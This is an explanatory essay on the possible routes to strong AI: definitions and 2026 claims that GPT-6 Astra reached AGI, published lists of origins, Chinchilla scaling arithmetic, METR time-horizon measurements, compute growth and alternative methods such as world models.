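# How strong artificial intelligence might first appear: the possible routes and who would choose to take them

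## What would count as strong AI, and how its possible origins are classified

Strong artificial intelligence (strong AI) is a machine system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers and writers have proposed several ways it might first appear. Engineers might build it by enlarging today's models or by finding a new method. AI systems might do much of the research that leads to better AI, general ability might arise from many connected programs, or scientists might copy the brain. Most of these routes need people with money and machines, so asking how strong AI might appear also means asking who would choose to build it.

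The phrase "strong AI" also has an older meaning. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally understand things, as a person does. He argued against this claim with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think the answers come from a native speaker, yet the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program does not amount to understanding. His argument does not limit what a program can do. If he is right, a program could still draft excellent contracts in Chinese without understanding a word, and a law firm that used it would need fewer lawyers. Defining strong AI by ability leaves open whether the machine has a mind.

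Most people in the field now use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for strong AI at about the human level, and "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people across nearly all fields. "Human level" is vague, since people differ. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Their example of superintelligence is a machine that reliably does better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only equalled human experts at everything would fall between the two definitions. They also expect the first AGI to have uneven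 abilities. Present models already exceed people at many tasks and fail at others, so a system that has caught up on its weak points will be superhuman on its strong ones.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs come closer to the ones its developers want. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one.

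### Whether AGI has already arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but the company made no formal claim to that effect in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). When journalists asked Brockman whether OpenAI was now officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question and replied that AGI is not a sharply bounded, measurable threshold (Blick, *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*). Days before the launch, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

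Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips that trained Astra, posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. He had already told a podcaster the same thing in March, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, so he has given two dates more than five months apart. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Marcus also objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* cites Marcus as saying that Astra meets one or two of the ten points in his own definition. But Marcus has a stake too, since the ten points come from a bet. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accepts that AGI is here in a feeble form but objects that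 several of the ten points describe something closer to superintelligence.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra has been tested on some work of this kind. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry a business workflow through several steps. On a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. These scores don't translate into a share of the economy, and without human scores on the same tasks they can't show whether Astra meets the definition. Still, 41.4% on multi-step workflows is weak evidence that it outperforms people at most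 paid work.

The test that both sides quote most is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring models) from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the model has to find out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The foundation's definition of AGI concerns learning: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the one model, and the difference lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the test:

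- With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write down. It scored 62.7%.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories. It scored 99.9%, and at its highest effort setting it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, which favours the second of these as the fair comparison with a person. But ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under the Standard conditions, and Astra fell well short of that. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and adds that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the benchmark's worlds are closed and deterministic.

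The date of "first appearance" is March 2026 or earlier in Huang's usage, about September in Brockman's, and still in the future in Marcus's. A forecast cannot really be right or wrong unless it names its definition and its test. If strong AI must be able to do nearly all intellectual tasks, the published results do not show that Astra qualifies, though they make it harder to treat strong AI as a remote possibility.

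### The published lists of origins

In *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed four ways in which intelligence greater than human might arise. Computers might reach it by themselves. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge thought that the first three depended largely on better hardware, and he inferred from its steady progress that one of the four would succeed within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without any agreed success. The list is still useful because it includes an origin that nobody designs, the network, and two in which a person remains part of the result, for which "artificial" intelligence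 is not quite the right name.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described five paths to strong AI in an article for The Conversation that year. Programmers could borrow working principles from the brain without copying its biological detail. They could derive intelligence from mathematics, or they could rely on brute computing force, for instance with genetic algorithms, which vary candidate programs at random and keep the better ones. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer. The fifth path is indirect, and would enhance human intelligence first so that people could make faster progress in computer science.

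Bostrom also ranked the paths by how well builders would have to understand their own work. He preferred mathematics because it would require that understanding, while brain-inspired design and brute force could succeed without full insight. He also expected the paths to overlap, since attempts at brain emulation would probably produce brain-inspired AI before a faithful copy. Current models look most like a blend of the two paths he considered undesirable. They are networks loosely inspired by the brain, and their developers train them with enormous amounts of compute and only partly understand the results.

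A list of possible origins can also start from products. A voice assistant might improve year after year until it could do anything. So might a program that writes advertisements or spam, an artificial programmer, a system that searches data for threats to national security, or a program that trades shares. The trading program is perhaps the most plausible candidate, because its owner profits from correct judgements about every kind of business. Generality would then be a by-product of commerce. One objection is that anyone who knows enough to make a product generally intelligent by accident also knows enough to do it on purpose. But people might use that knowledge to make money before anyone recognised that it was enough to build strong AI. Events have mostly supported the objection, since OpenAI pursues AGI as its stated purpose, though it also sells products along the way.

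The novelist David Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, sorts the possibilities into six categories. Four have counterparts in Bostrom's article or overlap with it: programmed logic, learning and evolving networks, emulation of the brain, and the enhancement of people (Brin adds animals). His third category is emergence, in which many "dumb" components combine and general intelligence appears unexpectedly in a system that nobody intended as a prototype for it. He thinks this is more likely to happen at trading firms than in armies, because the firms work in secret and without peer review, whereas "generals and admirals love off-switches". In 2026 the leading candidates for strong AI come from companies that announce them to the press, which weakens his argument about trading firms. It does less to ease his worry about secrecy, because a company can keep a model to itself.

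Brin's last category is a robot childhood. He suggests that a machine may need a child-like body, a foster family and a great deal of time to become intelligent. His evidence is that human infants become intelligent through years of crawling, falling and handling things under the care of adults. But present models have made great progress in mathematics, programming and office work without bodies, so a childhood seems unlikely to be necessary for intellectual tasks, though it might help with physical ones.

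Genewein and colleagues list four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up compute, models and data; shifting to a new method; forming groups of agents that act as one; and recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Progress on one pathway can help another, and they expect work on several at once. They take AGI as given, which may be why they don't include copying brains. The pathways differ in how much they apply to the first arrival of AGI.

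- **Scaling** carries over in part. Larger models, trained with more data and compute, have tended to perform better, and that pattern matters before AGI as much as after it. A second argument needs AGI to exist already: if people could run millions or billions of very fast copies of a human-level system, it would be hard to deny that the whole was superintelligent. A million copies of a system that cannot do a task may still be unable to do it.
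- **A new method** carries over completely, and may matter more for the first arrival than for the later step. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, which ends in a model with frozen parameters, is insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing pieces they mention include learning that continues after training and reliable decisions in interactive settings. They count most such additions as evolutions of the present method, and keep "paradigm shift" for something like a wholly new architecture. Brockman evidently stands outside the consensus.
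- **Groups of agents** need an amendment, because the members of the groups in the report are themselves AGIs. For a first arrival the members would have to be narrower, with the general ability belonging only to the network, an idea known as patchwork AGI. The argument from division of labour still applies to them.
- **Recursive improvement** carries over in a weak form. AI systems already help to write research code and design chips, and OpenAI used other models in a significant role to supervise Astra's training, as Fried reported. A loop that runs without people probably requires something close to AGI at the start.

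### Method, builder and the decision to build

These lists mix the question of how strong AI might be built, as in "brute force", with the question of who might build it, as in "a trading firm". A company, a government or a group of governments could each scale up a model. The technical steps might be almost identical, but entirely different people would be able to stop them. A route therefore needs both a method and a builder, and one route can combine several answers to these questions. For example, a company could train a larger model, put it to work on AI research, find a new method with its help and run the result as thousands of cooperating agents, which would combine all four of DeepMind's pathways in one route.

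On the builder's side, the relevant factor is the development choice, meaning the decision or chain of decisions without which a given strong AI would not exist or would not come into use. The chain has four steps, and different people may control each.

1. **To fund.** Investors, a board or a ministry commit money to chips, buildings and staff, usually before anyone knows what the resulting model will be able to do.
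2. **To train.** The developer starts the run that produces the model. For Astra this took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculation, at a site in Texas.
3. **To use internally.** The developer puts the model to work in its own business, before release or without any release.
4. **To release.** The developer gives outsiders access, to all of them or to a few. It may also publish the parameters for anyone to download, and then it cannot take the model back.

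A long time can pass between these steps. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests when it found that the model's skill at breaking into computer systems might reach a threshold the company calls critical, and it then gave access first to a limited set of organisations. It abandoned the planned rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, Live Science reports. A model can therefore exist for some time, or indefinitely, without being available to the public, and strong AI might first appear at the third step, where few outsiders could tell. The law hardly constrains the fourth step. Review before release is voluntary in America and absent in Europe, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), so the decision is largely left to the company.

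The chain fits some methods better than others. For whole brain emulation, scanning a brain and building the simulation would replace training. The chain fits patchwork AGI less well, because each component would have its own chain, with its own funders and release, and perhaps nobody would ever make a decision about the whole system.

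## Scaling up the present kind of model

Developers might reach strong AI by continuing to train larger networks on more data with more chips, until a model can do nearly all intellectual work. This route needs no wholly new idea, though engineers would have to make many small improvements. Of the four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe, only this one has enough history to fit a forecast to.

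### Where the compute goes

A developer can spend compute in three places. The first is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and some of the reasoning that people put into writing, because these help it predict the next token. It can continue almost any text, but it isn't yet much good at carrying out a job.

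The second is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the good scores. It works best where a computer can do the scoring, for example by checking the answer to a sum or running code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, regards such tasks as natural targets for the method.

The third is computation at the time of use. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or work as an agent for hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that without written reasoning ("no-CoT" means no chain of thought), Astra probably succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Models that are allowed to reason in writing and use tools succeed at software tasks that take a person many hours. The two sets of tasks are different, so one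 can't just divide one figure by the other, but the extra computation clearly matters a lot.

These uses compete for the same chips. A very large model is expensive to run, which leaves less money for long reasoning, so Genewein and colleagues expect model sizes to grow more slowly.

### What ten times more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. The best-known one is the work of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

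L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so lower is better.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of tokens in the training data.
- **E** is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable.
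- **A** and **a** are fitted constants that describe how the error shrinks as the model grows. **B** and **b** do the same for data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the available compute limits how large N and D can be together. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the dataset in equal proportion. Other developers had mostly been enlarging the model. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that, for models of that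 period, following the new rule was equivalent to having between 1.75 and 4 times as much compute, with larger gains for larger models.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, which was odd, because Chinchilla itself had 20. One of the original team then confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the printed values worse. The corrected fit agrees with the ratio of 20:

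L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At Chinchilla's size the second term is 0.082 and the third is 0.075, so the loss is about 1.974. If the developer gets ten times the compute, N and D should grow in equal proportion and their product must grow tenfold. Each therefore grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms shrink to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss falls to about 1.921.

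The tenfold increase cuts the part of the loss above the floor E by a third. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%, but even at the floor it would be just 16.2%. Another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left. Each tenfold increase therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before, by 0.053 for the first and 0.035 for the second.

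The Chinchilla formula's advice on how to divide a training budget has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that an ambiguity of up to 15.2% in the reported model sizes makes no meaningful difference to the main results. The formula has been less reliable for predicting results at much larger scales. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), a Chinchilla formula fitted to small runs predicts the loss of much larger ones poorly, and the errors grow with the gap in compute. Developers also break the 20-to-1 rule on purpose. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a firm that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

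A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a formula that converts a loss of 1.921 into the skill of running a business or proving a theorem. Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that better prediction contributes a lot to ability. They describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. But prediction could in principle provide most of what AIXI does, and pretraining on the text of the internet is arguably a crude, feasible version of that part. Developers would still have to add planning and search.

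They call this argument incomplete and also give a reason to doubt it. Naive search fails in practically every domain that isn't a toy, including chess, so more compute may not mean more intelligence even if intelligence is a kind of search. Chess programs improved because programmers found better ways to decide which moves to examine, and compute helped when combined with those ideas.

### How fast effective compute grows

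Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a developer's existing chips can do the work of twice as many. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly factors.

- **Better hardware, 1.5 times.** Compute per dollar has improved at about this rate for six decades, which makes this the least uncertain factor.
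- **More spending on hardware, 2.5 times.** This is the average of roughly the last decade. It depends on what investors decide every year, so of the three it seems the most likely to stop abruptly.
- **Better algorithms, 3 times.** The longest series concerns image recognition, where the compute needed to match a famous network of 2012 fell at this rate. Studies of language models give similar or higher rates over a shorter period, and one estimate for modern models is about 6 times.

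The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10. The first two factors together make 3.75, close to the observed growth of the largest training runs, about 4 times a year. At 10 times a year, the total growth over three years would be 1,000 times. The uncertainties also multiply over those years. If spending stopped growing, the yearly rate would be 4.5 and the three-year total would be about 90. If spending kept growing and the higher estimate for algorithms were correct, the total would be about 11,000.

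Algorithms are the largest factor in the central estimate. They come from research, so "scaling" is a slightly misleading name for this route, and AI systems that help with research could change its speed.

### Time horizons

The most quoted evidence that ability has followed compute comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR collects software tasks and pays people to do them. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length, and where nobody succeeded METR uses an estimate. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. In its simplest form the curve is

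chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of three hours thus means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person three hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for three hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* list METR's values for the models up to February 2026. The last row shows METR's lower bound for a model that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had ready a little later.

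| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR (2026) estimated in January, using an enlarged set of tasks, that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The older set gave 165 days. Part of the apparent speed therefore came from the change of tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

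The values at the bottom of the table are much less certain than those at the top. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task set contains few very long tasks, and that the human times for these are more often guesses. The best models also solve nearly everything in the set, which leaves METR with too few failures to tell where a model's ability ends. Her 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable for that set of tasks.

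Metavert's figures for 80% success are a further reason for caution. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. Either the newer model gained mainly on long tasks that it still failed half the time, or the doubling was largely noise. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success threshold ignores reliability altogether, and would like to see 95% or 99%. Fitting METR's curve to the two published points for Opus 4.6 gives a 95% horizon of roughly five minutes, if the curve holds for tasks that short.

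Equal multiples of human time may well not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for a model, and that difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If he is right, most of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 was within the easier range, and the progress since then is more impressive than a straight line on the usual chart would suggest.

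The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

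On 20 November 2026 METR replaced the chart. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

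### Capability indices and saturated tests

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, using a method known as benchmark stitching. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistician can estimate from their scores how capable each model is and how hard each test is, and so compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

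Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in the ECI and several other measures, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused much of it, rather than larger pretraining runs. The acceleration may be partly a one-off. A developer that uses a small share of its compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that share many times over, but once reinforcement learning takes up much of the total, its compute can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI also notes that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

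Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI assistance in research. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both explanations may be partly right, but a rise in the index doesn't by itself show that scaling caused it.

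Hard tests have lately stayed difficult for months rather than years. METR introduced its enlarged set of tasks at the end of January 2026, and by 5 March Cotra called it nearly saturated. In January she had predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 got about halfway there within weeks. The team that tested Astra without written reasoning was similarly surprised, because its median forecast, made with data up to April 2026, was that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028. ARC-AGI-3 is also close to saturated, at least under the more generous of its two test conditions.

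### Test scores and actual work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that results on METR's original tasks provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. A computer can score all of the tasks, which excludes most work that depends on taste. They involve no other agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times came from a very small and biased sample of people. METR had already acknowledged the problems with the tasks, and the November tasks are partly an attempt to fix them.

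Companies have begun to publish figures on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. If a 12-hour horizon carried over to this work, the agents would have completed more than half of the tasks in each group.

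Using the same sort of data, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability indices are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR timed skilled people who were new to the problem. An expert already familiar with it may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside a company. Adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would still leave a factor of three or four, much of which is presumably due to the messiness of real work.

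If horizons double every four months, a fourfold gap between tests and real work would be made up in eight months, and Naam concedes that steady exponential growth would soon make up even a hundredfold gap. His more serious claim is that the horizon in real work is growing much more slowly than the one in tests. The published series from inside companies covers less than a year, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports, so the data are not yet enough to show whether he is right. They do seem to show that a 16-hour horizon in tests does not mean 16 hours of anybody's actual job.

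### What could stop the trend

**Data.** If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, a tenfold increase in compute needs about 3.2 times as much text, and a thousandfold increase needs about 32 times as much. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Filtering stretches the supply, and images, sound and video add to it. Models can also write their own training text, but today's systems tend to get worse when trained on it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces new experience by attempting tasks in simulations or in the world, is more promising. It works well for mathematics and code, but a strong AI would also have to do work in which success is hard to define or takes years to show, and there the method is much weaker.

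**Chips, electricity and money.** These limits are linked, because developers need money to buy chips and electricity to run them. Astra was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each draws one to two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site needs about 100 to 200 megawatts. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, it will be nearly sixteen times higher in three years. At a constant price per chip, that would pay for about 1.6 million chips, which would need 1.6 to 3.1 gigawatts. A single developer's largest site would then use the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why growth at this pace would soon depend on building power stations and chip factories, which takes years.

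Genewein and colleagues reply that investors are already paying for energy production and gigawatt-scale data centres, and that designs which activate only part of the network for each token save compute and power. They add that progress would continue even if spending levelled off, because better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold cut each year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. That would spread existing abilities very widely, but it is less clear whether it would produce new ones.

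**Learning after training.** After six months at a firm, an employee knows its customers and internal disputes, whereas a model with frozen parameters starts each job as it did on the first day. Developers work around this with written notes, longer inputs and frequent new versions. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that such workarounds can help a lot, but a short game is very different from six months of office work. Genewein and colleagues also list very long inputs and robust planning among the weaknesses of present models. If the workarounds fail, scaling alone will not be enough and developers will need a different method.

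During its review of Anthropic, METR found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the review. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

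### A route without a moment of arrival

If none of these limits binds and the trend continues until some model qualifies as strong AI, people might not notice at the time. Loss falls smoothly, and a model's time horizon depends on the chosen success rate, shifting by hours or days if the threshold is 80% instead of 50%. Tests saturate just as the models become interesting, and METR takes time to measure each model and leaves some out. Since abilities are uneven, a model might also be superhuman at mathematics for years before it could plan a research programme. Genewein and colleagues suspect that even AGI will arrive through a series of changes rather than a single great step.

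The date when strong AI appears is even harder to fix because a model's abilities depend partly on how much computation it uses when it runs. The same model may fall short of a definition of strong AI when it reasons for a minute and meet it when it reasons for a week at great expense. Strong AI could then appear without any new training, once a customer paid for the longer run.

Scaling spreads the decision to develop strong AI across many people, who may never meet to decide whether to build it. A board approves a data centre, a research manager divides the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, other staff choose which tasks the model will practise, and a product team sets how long it may reason at each price. Each is choosing a somewhat better model than the last for ordinary commercial reasons, and each could truthfully say that someone else took the decisive step.

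Some people have far more say than others over whether models are scaled up. Frontier training runs are few and expensive, and each has a start date and a small number of people who can refuse to begin it. They would have to refuse before the results were known, based on a forecast, and forecasts for three years ahead differ by a factor of more than a hundred in effective compute alone.

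## A new method, possibly found by a small group

Only a few firms can pay for the training runs that scaling requires. If someone found a method that learned as much with far less computation, many more people could build strong AI. In one of the older AI safety scenarios, a small team does this in a basement. For that to happen, present models would have to lack something that more scaling would not add, and the missing piece would have to be cheap once somebody understood it.

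### What present models might lack

Large language models (LLMs) are the text-predicting networks behind today's leading systems. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes they lack a model of the physical world. A written account of a falling glass leaves out most of what a child learns by dropping one. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up called AMI. These are programs that predict what will happen next in an environment, including the effects of an agent's actions.

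LeCun's design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns the present observation x, say a few frames of video, into a list of numbers. A predictor P takes that list and an action a, and guesses the list that the encoder will produce from the next frames, y. Training reduces the gap between the guess and the result:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Predicting every pixel would waste effort on details like the movement of leaves in the wind. JEPA can leave such details out because it compares lists rather than pictures. An encoder that gave the same list for everything would have no prediction error but would have learned nothing, so the designers must also make it give different scenes different lists. To plan, an agent would try out sequences of actions inside the model and carry out the one with the best predicted outcome.

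AMI has $1.03 billion to develop this, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the training target but showed that current models remain brittle. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that in September AMI's Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no timetable for products. Other groups already have usable world models. In November a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which takes a starting scene and a written action and produces a video of what may follow, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). This may be useful for robots, but it is far from the ability to draft a contract.

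David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system which learns mainly by imitating people will struggle to get beyond what people know. They propose agents that learn from their own experience instead, in one continuous stream lasting months or years. These agents would act on the world through tools and sensors, and their rewards would come from measurable effects rather than a person's opinion of an answer. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

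Developers have adopted about half of this. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. But developers still freeze the model's parameters when training ends. An agent that kept adjusting them would risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills. No developer has yet shown a frontier model that learns from its work for a year without this happening.

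François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, thinks the missing ability is learning new skills efficiently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) summarises his objection to ordinary tests, which is that a developer can raise a system's score with large amounts of data or narrow optimisation, and the score then reveals little about how well the system generalises. Chollet proposes a method that combines neural networks with program search. The system looks for a short program that explains the few examples it has seen, and a network suggests which programs to try first because there are far too many to test them all. He co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to work on this method.

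Byrnes (2025), who researches the safety of brain-like AI, makes a more radical proposal in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units. The design has to fit in the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers.

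Byrnes contrasts this with imitation. A model learns to say what people say in a given context, whereas a person who doesn't understand a remark notices and asks. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, and he doubts that an LLM trained without grammatical text would do the same. There are now dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, but they contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are toy models.

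The cortex may not be the right place to look. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, expected the main gap to come from the regions below the cortex, which have no equivalent in an LLM. If so, strong AI might be an LLM with some extra parts. The new method would then differ much less from the present one, and would favour the companies that already own the best LLMs.

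### ARC-AGI-3 as a test

Claims that a method can never do something are hard to check, but some critics have named specific tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because it measures learning in unfamiliar surroundings. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1%, and six months later Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

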